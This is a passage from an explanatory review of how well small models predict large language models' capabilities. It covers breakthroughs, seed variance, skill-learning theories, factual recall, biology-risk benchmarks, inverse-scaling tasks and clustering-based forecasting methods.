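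Some of this steepness comes from multiplying the probabilities to get the score. It is more useful for a forecaster to know that the average was misleading, because it rose while the model still couldn't produce the right colour. Partial credit helps only if it also shows which part is missing.

The team also worked out how long a model needs to collect all the skills for a task. If it learns each missing skill with probability q in each period, the chance that it has all n skills after t periods is

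(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

With q = 5%, a model has a 50% chance of having one particular skill after about 14 periods, all ten skills after 53 and all hundred skills after 97. Needing more skills delays success and makes the rise sharper, but the delay grows slowly with the number of skills. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying results from such a small system directly to large models. They also tracked progress during training, not across model sizes.

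### Runs that differ only by chance

A breakthrough can also depend on luck. A number called the seed sets a model's random starting values and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of many sizes, using 200 seeds per size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

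At many sizes, some runs produced models that could handle the longer numbers and others produced models that mostly failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful runs. But someone who trained one model per size would usually see a failure at one size and a success at the next, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. Other seeds gave a nearly straight line on the same task and sizes.

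The split remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain it. There was also a true size threshold, below which no seed worked. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the addition models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use.) Most runs needed larger models than that, so a single run per size would overestimate the threshold.

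On the counting task, the average score fell and then recovered as models became wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, and only the share of runs that succeeded dipped. A curve that seems to reverse may therefore hide steady improvement.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao's team reset the final layers of two existing models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times per mixture for the smaller model. With 5% MMLU questions, almost every run scored near zero. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around the guessing level or better. The larger model succeeded consistently with 10%. The runs that scored near zero had failed to give valid answers, so this experiment mainly shows luck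 in relearning the answer format and is weaker evidence about knowledge of the subjects.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same kind of luck in ordinary pretraining. They studied Pythia, a public family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next.

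The jump happened when several attention heads learned which parts of the input to attend to. When the team copied the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads from the version just after a jump into the version just before it, and changed nothing else, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. In artificial tasks, such patterns were harder to learn when the input was longer, and a longer input could turn a task that models solved completely into one on which they made no progress. Tasks that depend on finding a few relevant items in a long text may therefore be especially prone to breakthroughs.

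Repeating the small runs helps with this problem. Suppose a model of some size has a 20% chance of learning a skill. One run will probably miss it, but ten runs will include at least one success 89% of the time, and the forecaster can extrapolate from the share of successes. The developer will still train the large model only once, so a forecast near the threshold should give the probability of success and the expected score if the model succeeds. Nobody has repeated this experiment with the largest models, and it is unclear how much luck matters at that size.

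### Skills learned in order of use

If individual skills appear abruptly, we need to explain why the loss law is smooth. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which it either has or lacks. In this model, the network learns the most frequently used ones first because they reduce the loss most. Their frequencies follow a power law, with the r-th skill useful for a share of predictions proportional to r^−(1+α).

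After a network has learned the first n skills, the avoidable loss comes from the predictions that need the rest. Summing r^−(1+α) over positions beyond n gives a total proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N, and this loss falls as N^−α, the same form as the model-size term in the loss law. Each new skill produces a small, sudden drop in loss, and with enough skills the drops merge into a smooth curve.

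Michaud's team checked this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. Each required determining whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The average loss followed a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more frequent subtasks.

The results were less clear for real language, where the loss on some tokens dropped at one Pythia model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but gradual learning would explain it too. The team also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters affected their prediction, hoping that each group would correspond to a skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The difference is within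 the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2, so this result only weakly supports the theory.

According to this theory, scores on a test extrapolate well if its questions draw on many skills spread across the order in which the network learns them, because each increase in scale adds a few more correct answers. Scores jump suddenly if the test depends on one skill, or on several that the network learns at about the same time. When a question needs several skills, models can answer it only once they have learned the rarest one.

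Under this theory, one could also forecast a skill that no small model has by estimating how often it would be useful in the training text. With α = 0.083, the value measured for Pythia, a skill that is useful a tenth as often as another should appear in a model with about eight times as many parameters. Michaud's team raises the idea of forecasting from frequency but doesn't test it. Estimating the frequency of three-digit multiplication in web text may be feasible, but it is much less clear how to estimate the frequency of a skill such as keeping track of a plan.

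Frequency probably isn't the only thing that determines the order in which models learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews newer work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which splitting the loss by type of example revealed breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) accepts that skills are separate, but points out that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under the simplest training algorithm, which developers of large models don't normally use. Models might therefore learn a rare skill with easy prerequisites earlier than its frequency suggests.

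### Combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) asked what the loss law implies for combinations of skills. They assume that understanding a short text requires several skills drawn at random from a long list. For example, to understand "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader must work out who "they" are and know something about permits and protests. Arora and Goyal also assume that a model's avoidable loss closely tracks its mistakes on simple questions about the text.

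The loss law implies that a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the avoidable loss. If texts are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as wrong when the model makes a mistake on either half, pairs have about twice the error rate of single texts. The larger model therefore does about as well on pairs as the smaller one did on single texts, and each pair needs twice as many skills. Arora and Goyal derive from this that a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. A model that is good at individual skills should be as good at pairs of skills after one such increase and at groups of four after two.

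The p^k formula gives the same result, since halving the error rate per step lets a model complete twice as many steps with the same overall success rate. But p^k assumes that errors are independent, whereas Arora and Goyal make no assumption about where errors occur and rely on text mixing skills at random. Their rule also gives only a minimum rate of improvement, so models could improve faster.

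The model can't have learned all these combinations from examples. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 ways to choose eight in order, far more than the number of tokens in any training set. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) picked skills at random and asked chatbots to write a short text that used all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, and the team calculated that it had probably not seen many of those combinations in training. This supports the claim that models combine skills in new ways, but it doesn't test the predicted doubling with scale.

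*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) examines scale more directly, using small models trained on artificial data. Accuracy at combining known relations improved steadily with model size. Analogies, which require carrying a relation over from one set of items to another, did not follow this pattern. The narrowest models almost never learned them, medium ones often did, and the widest did worse than the medium ones. A smooth trend in combining relations may therefore not extend to a related kind of reasoning.

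Arora and Goyal's theory is more encouraging for forecasters than Michaud's because it predicts that models will improve steadily at combining skills once they have the individual skills. Its guarantee covers most combinations in text like the training data, but a model could still fail on any particular one. The theory also starts from the average loss over all text, and Arora and Goyal say it can't predict how fast the loss falls in a specialised area such as mathematics. Forecasting performance on one specialised task with many steps still requires measuring the steps of that task.

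## Tasks that rest on memorised facts

A model can say where Dante was born if it stored the answer during training, without working through a chain of steps. Facts are therefore a simple case for the theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn separate items one by one, starting with the most frequently used. On this theory, a single fact should appear suddenly at some scale, while scores on a test of many facts should improve smoothly. "Beyond the Imitation Game", the BIG-bench paper, reports such smooth improvement on knowledge-heavy tasks.

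### Why the average is smooth

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, in five groups of 20 that differ in how many training documents contain the answer. In this example, a model with 10 million parameters learns facts that appear in 100,000 documents, and a fact ten times rarer needs a model ten times larger. The table shows how many questions each model gets right.

| Documents with the answer | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
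|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Test score | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

A forecaster with only the three smallest models sees a gain of 20 points per tenfold increase and correctly predicts 80% for the fourth model, even though none of the three has answered any question in the fourth group. The prediction is right only because the questions are spread evenly over the groups. If all 100 questions came from the fourth group, there would be a breakthrough at the fourth model, with scores of 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%.

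Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, built a real test along these lines, with 200 questions in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy within a tier follows an S-curve, and the average of seven shifted S-curves is close to a straight line. Across 93 models with public parameters, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion in size, the line had an R² of 0.91. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for.)

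Some of this regularity comes from the design. Li dropped questions that a larger reference model got wrong and a smaller one got right, and the even tiers make a straight line more likely. If Li had drawn questions at random from all the facts on the web, most would have been about very rare facts, and the curve would probably have started low and bent upwards.

### Frequency in the training data

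*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between frequency and recall on existing trivia questions. For each question, the team counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

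People who could see the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. The team also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The retrained model had about 30% less training text, which may explain some of the drop, but the retraining experiment is still much better evidence of cause than the correlation alone.

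On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size (R² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, millions of times more than any model in the fit. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it suggests that making models larger is a very slow way to teach them rare facts.

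### How many facts fit in a model

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies so that they knew exactly how much information the training text contained. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to record, and a university chosen from 300 takes about 8. With birthplace, degree subject and employer, each person's details take about 47 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly 4 million people.

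Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured how many facts from real company records a model could learn with at least 95% accuracy. This number rose in proportion to model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. However, the models were tiny and mostly trained on facts alone, repeated many times. In a separate experiment on facts from Wikidata, a public database, capacity again rose in proportion to model size. The fitted line implies that storing all 15 billion Wikidata facts would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

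Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

σ is a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1, P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of published works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.13 at 10 billion parameters, 0.40 at 100 billion and 0.75 at 1 trillion.

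Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. But the formula accounts for only 60% of the variation, and models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. Within single model families, size alone accounted for 74% to 94% of the variation, though some families had only three sizes. A developer's own smaller models should therefore predict its larger ones better than a formula fitted to many developers' models.

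### Parameters or training text

Developers can split the same training compute differently between parameters and text, as with Gopher and Chinchilla, and the best split depends on the task. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and varied the split within each budget. The best split for factual questions used more parameters and less text than the split that minimised loss on general text. The best split for programming, their stand-in for reasoning, used fewer parameters and more text than that baseline.

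The training mixture explains part of this difference, since adding code to it moved the best split for programming towards larger models. But facts still needed more parameters than code when each made up the same share of the text. The team suspects that facts are harder to compress.

A capability curve plotted against compute doesn't show how the compute was split between parameters and training tokens. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^22 operations, and so does a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the first can store 20 billion bits of facts and the second only 4 billion. If the small models all trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the large model trains on 500, a forecast from compute will probably overestimate the large model's factual recall.

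Compute is an even worse predictor for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their compute depends on the number of parameters in use, but Li found that the total number of parameters predicted recall of obscure facts better, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41 for the number in use.

Li also compared 100 models by release date and found no clear improvement in recall of obscure facts at a given size. Other researchers have found that newer models match much larger old ones on standard benchmarks. Li's result is a trend across releases, not a ladder forecast, but it suggests that a curve of factual recall against parameters may stay valid longer than a curve for reasoning when developers change their methods.

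### Facts that models learn all at once

The toy test becomes a breakthrough when all its facts are equally rare. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in real models in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies, each appearing equally often, into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly to more than 60%. The loss showed the same jump, so a finer metric would not have removed it. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

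The team explains this as competition for limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its parameters for general patterns in web text. As the model grows, those patterns bring smaller and smaller gains, until storing a biography lowers the loss more. If the avoidable loss on web text falls as A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity, the gain from a little more capacity falls as 1/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing once its frequency is above a threshold that shrinks at the same rate:

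threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

To test this, the team made some biographies much more common than others. They measured an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. This means a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. So the minimum frequency a fact needs to be learned changes predictably with model size, even though each group of equally common facts becomes learnable suddenly.

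Small models may therefore show no sign of what a larger model can recall in a narrow specialist field. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in real text, which mixes facts of differing frequency and difficulty. How visible it is in a particular field depends on how much the field's facts vary in these two respects.

Changing the training data can also move the threshold far. Gu's team trained 410-million-parameter models on subsets of a larger set of biographies, keeping the biographies' share of the training text fixed. Accuracy reached 40% with 56% of the biographies, but was near zero with 62.5%, when each biography came up less often. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding seven tokens of useless text for every useful one cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20 if each fact came up 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it came up 1,000 times. Putting a special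 marker at the start of useful passages reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. Predictions from a ladder of small models trained on one mixture could therefore be badly wrong about rare facts in a model trained on another.

### Which items a larger model will memorise

The total amount a model memorises is easier to forecast than which items it will memorise. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the rate of memorisation rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) examines whether small models can be used to predict which sequences a large one will memorise. It counts a sequence as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens from the training data, reproduces the next 32 exactly.

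The table compares smaller Pythia models with the one that has 12 billion parameters. The last column follows from the other two by division.

| Model size | Share of its memorised sequences that the 12-billion model also memorised | Share of the 12-billion model's sequences that it had memorised | Number memorised, relative to the 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 96% | 20% | 21% |
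| 410 million | 94% | 40% | 43% |
| 1.4 billion | 93% | 55% | 60% |
| 6.9 billion | 88% | 80% | 90% |

If a small model has memorised a sequence, the large model almost certainly will too. If it hasn't, we can infer little about the large model, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model missed 45% of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised. Most of those misses occur because the smaller model memorised only 60% as many sequences, so it could not have covered more than 60% of the larger model's. The counts in the last column rise fairly steadily with model size, so a forecaster could have predicted the larger model's count, but not which new sequences it would memorise.

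Testing the large model partway through training didn't solve the problem. After about a sixth of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised only half of the early sequences that it would reproduce at the end. These results concern exact passages, and a model can know a fact without reciting any passage that contains it. But they suggest that we can't safely conclude a large model won't know a particular fact just because a small one doesn't.

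### Looking facts up and declining to answer

A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have stored it. Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs that a simple search program had found for each question. Accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, but most for rare ones, and the models' weakness on those disappeared. The score then depends on how well the search works and the model reads, so a curve based on stored facts no longer predicts it.

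Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers also change the curve. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and gives zero for declining to answer. Suppose a small model answers 20% of the questions correctly and declines the rest, while a larger one answers 40% correctly and the rest wrongly. The small model scores 20 and the larger one scores −20, although the larger one gives twice as many correct answers.

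Similarly, among real models, GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. A forecaster therefore needs to predict how often a model will guess as well as how much it knows, and guessing depends heavily on post-training.

### Tests of hazardous biological knowledge

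Developers use factual tests to estimate whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced one of the best known, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.)

WMDP scores seem to track general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, into a single capability score and compared it with safety tests across dozens of models. It reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. On that scale, more capable models did worse on measures of weaponisation risk such as WMDP, which means that they knew more hazardous material. The study compared finished models rather than forecasting from a ladder, but its results suggest that WMDP is much like other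 exams.

A developer can deliberately remove hazardous knowledge from a model after pretraining. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that lowered scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions further than an earlier method did and preserved slightly more of the MMLU score. Even an accurate forecast from pretraining would overestimate the treated model's biology and cybersecurity scores.

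The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Only 107 of them can be answered without images, and experts scored 21.1% on those. With 107 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

The scoring could also make this test's curve rise more steeply than the models' underlying knowledge. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and a model has to identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If a question has six statements and errors are independent, raising accuracy on each statement from 80% to 90% doubles the chance of getting the whole question right, from 26% to 53%. The same effect occurs with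 sums when every digit has to be correct.

High scores on this test don't establish practical ability, because it is a written test. Across eight sets of written biology tasks that included this test, Zhang's team found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The team also cites an earlier result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test.

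*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that modelled part of virology work in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The team chose language models with strong results on biology benchmarks, but 5.2% of the novices who could use them completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

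Those percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit; its margin of error extends to a 2.6-fold increase in the completion rate. The group with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, which a count of finished workflows misses. Newer models may help more. But to predict laboratory success from a forecast test score, researchers would need to know how success changes as the score rises, which one trial with models from a single summer can't show.

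## Competing shortcuts and mixtures of easy and hard questions

On some tasks, larger models score worse than smaller ones even though they predict text better. Lourie, Hu and Cho found such curves among the irregular tasks they counted. A common explanation is that the task contains an easier rule that gives wrong answers. Small models can't apply either rule, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the easy rule and do worse than guessing, and large models may learn the intended rule and recover. Inverse scaling means that the score falls with scale, and U-shaped scaling means that it falls and then rises.

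### How two improving skills can lower a score

NeQA is a test made by adding "not" to existing science and common-sense questions. In one question, the model must pick what a beagle is not a type of, and the options include "dog" and "pigeon". A model that can classify beagles but doesn't account for the "not" will choose "dog".

Suppose a model knows the underlying fact with probability a and, when it does, takes account of the "not" with probability n. When it doesn't know the fact, it guesses between the two options. Its score is then

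(1 − a)/2 + a × n

The table uses invented values for five models of rising size.

| Model | Knows the fact (a) | Takes account of "not" (n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 32% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 95% |

Both skills improve at every step, but the score halves before it recovers. Knowing more facts lowers the score as long as the model misses the "not" more than half the time. A forecaster with only the first three scores would probably predict a further fall.

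### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes. The organisers tested the entries on models from several companies, trained with 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Some of the models were private, so entrants couldn't tailor tasks to those models' quirks. On every winning task, people agreed with at least 98% of the sampled answers, so wrong answer keys don't explain the results.

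The organisers sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes:

| Likely cause | Example task | Typical mistake of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| An easier task resembles the real one | NeQA | Answering as if the "not" were missing |
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | End the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Writing "fonder" |
| The training text contains human errors | Judge this argument: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet | Calling the valid argument invalid |
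| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | Judge whether a bet was wise | Judging by whether the bet paid off |

The betting task is called Hindsight Neglect. Its prompt gives ten worked examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question describes someone who took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and won. The bet was still a bad one, but a model that has learned from the examples to match its answer to the outcome will label it good.

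A fall in accuracy as models get larger doesn't always show that they have learned a wrong rule. In Modus Tollens, the task about John's pet, the right answer is always "yes". Most of the smaller models scored near 100% and most of the larger ones near 0%, which could be because the larger models favoured a different word. The small models' high scores are therefore poor evidence that they understood the logic.

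### Tasks that turned upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance followed a U-shaped curve on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four.

The recoveries were often small. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including NeQA, larger PaLM models still scored below small ones. Each PaLM curve also covers only four model sizes, so some of the upturns depend on a single model. Wei and colleagues speculated, but didn't test, that large models learn to ignore the easier task. They found that adding one worked example to the prompt made the four remaining curves U-shaped or flat, so the shape depends on the prompt as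 well as the task.

The most dramatic reversal was GPT-4's score of 100% on Hindsight Neglect, after OpenAI reported that accuracy had fallen with each larger or newer model from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. This trend comes from successive models rather than a ladder. GPT-4 also did almost perfectly on Modus Tollens, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on the task of changing the endings of familiar sayings.

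These results come from older models, and developers of current frontier models don't appear to publish scores on the eleven tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) came closest to an update by testing reasoning models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Letting the models reason for longer did little harm on the prize tasks, but it lowered some scores on new tasks designed to distract them. When irrelevant mathematics surrounded a question about how many fruits someone had, Claude Opus 4's score fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. These experiments varied reasoning length, not training compute, so they don't show how the scores change with model scale.

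Inverse scaling still occurs in ordinary tests. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared 31 models and found that those with at most 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 7.7% of 1,485 benchmark questions. Asking for brief answers raised the larger models' accuracy on these questions by 26 points and lowered the smaller models' by 3. Some of the gap was probably chance, because Hakim selected the questions on which small models had done better. But the larger models' gain suggests that long-winded answers caused some of their errors.

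Models that also process images show similar reversals. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 subtasks, including jigsaw puzzles and locating objects, on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of four model families.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A test can also look flat because its questions follow opposite trends. The invented test below has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with four options. The figures are the average probability a model gives to the right option.

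| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 55% | 30% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The first three models seem to be guessing, and the fourth seems to improve suddenly. Scoring parts of the test separately shows that performance was already changing across the first three models.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 56 published models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks. They sorted each test's questions by how well the smaller models did on them. For MMLU, these were models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 operations, the threshold where overall accuracy starts to climb. Among the smaller models, performance on the hardest questions first fell with scale and then began to recover,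 while performance on the easiest rose and then dipped. Beyond the threshold, performance improved on both groups of questions.

Some of the hard questions contain a visible trap, such as one that asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the small models gave 18% of the probability to the right option and 29% to one that would be right without "doesn't". The dip on easy questions is harder to explain. Wu and Lo compare it to double descent, in which a network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, but they didn't test whether the cause is the same.

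Sorting the questions by how small models answered them may exaggerate the pattern. If small models were only guessing, the questions on which several happened to favour the right letter would end up in the easy group. Sorting with half of the small models and plotting the other half would show how much of the gap between the groups is due to luck.

The pattern is also not universal. On ARC and HellaSwag, where overall scores rise steadily, most groups of questions improved steadily too. The pattern partly depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, the hardest groups fell to nearly zero and stayed there, because accuracy gives no partial credit.

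They then fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged the two forecasts and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the later rise in accuracy, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models missed it. But they chose where to end the fit by looking at the complete curve, which a real forecaster can't do. With their usual settings, the MMLU forecast failed when they ended the fit at 2 × 10^22 operations instead of 3 × 10^22.

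### Forecasting groups of questions separately

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, developed a more detailed version of this idea at ByteDance. They trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture of text. The large model used about 27 times the compute of the largest small one. The method has six steps:

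1. Each small model answers every question 100 times, which gives its pass rate on that question.
2. The forecaster sets aside any question that no small model ever solved.
3. A clustering program groups questions whose pass rates change in similar ways. For example, a question with pass rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 35% across four sizes would join one with 6%, 11%, 18% and 37%. Each group needs at least ten questions, and the program leaves out questions that fit nowhere.
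4. The forecaster fits a curve to each group and discards groups that barely improve with compute or seem to have a very low ceiling.
5. The remaining curves give a forecast for each group, and their average, weighted by group size, gives a score for the predictable part of the test.
6. A second curve converts that score to one for the whole test. The forecaster fits it to models whose scores on both are known.

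The curve in step 4 is

score = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here g is the guessing level, C is training compute, a and b control the improvement, and c lowers the ceiling. The formula assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly is e^(−loss), which works for an average only if the questions are similar. If two questions have losses of 0.1 and 3, the model solves them 90% and 5% of the time, or 48% on average. Using their average loss of 1.55 instead would give 21%. Grouping similar questions greatly reduces this error.

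On eight benchmarks, the forecasts missed by 1.55 points on average and 2.7 at worst, while the best of four other methods missed by 3.1 on average and 6.0 at worst. But the team fitted the conversion curve in step 6 partly to scores from Qwen2-72B, an existing model about the same size as the target. Without Qwen2-72B, the average error was 2.65 points. That is the fairer figure for a forecast from small models alone, and it is only slightly better than the 3.1 from the best other method.

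The method also doesn't cover multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. Xu and colleagues add that it works poorly when the target model has only about 10 billion parameters, because the smaller models used for the forecast fail too many questions.

### What happens to the discarded questions

Discarding questions does little harm to a forecast if their scores rise and fall with those of the remaining questions. On BIG-bench Hard, the predictable part contained 53% of the questions, but the forecast for the whole test was off by only 0.5 points.

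The result on MATH, a set of competition problems, is less reassuring. The predictable part contained 77% of the questions, and its forecast missed by 0.8 points. Without Qwen2-72B, the forecast for the whole test missed by 4.0 points. Together, these errors mean that the implied forecast for the other 23% was wrong by 14 to 20 points. Many of those questions were hard problems on which even the 12-billion-parameter model scored near zero.

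A task made entirely of such questions would leave nothing to extrapolate in step 5 or convert in step 6. Xu's team acknowledges that it can't estimate when a large model will start solving questions that every small model fails. A low average error on broad benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the method could forecast a narrow, difficult ability. A forecaster could add easier questions of the same type, but would then have to assume that progress on them predicts progress on the hard ones.

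### Signs of a coming reversal

A score well below chance is the clearest warning in small models. Guessing doesn't produce such a score on a large test with a balanced answer key, so the models must consistently favor wrong answers. A shortcut that leads larger models to give one wrong option more probability may also explain some of the unpredictability that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the probabilities of wrong options.

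An upturn may show in the probability of the right option before it shows in accuracy. Forecasters can look for an upturn by splitting questions by difficulty, and they can test the suspected shortcut directly. For NeQA, they can ask the same questions with and without "not". If models improve on the plain questions and get worse on the negated ones, they are probably missing the negation. Wei and colleagues caution that this kind of test is imperfect, because skill at the easier task may also help with the real one.

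None of these signs gives the scale at which a score will reverse direction, and McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knows how to predict it. A curve can also reverse more than once. On a task that involved copying sentences with their mistakes intact, one large model's accuracy fell, rose and fell again during a single training run.

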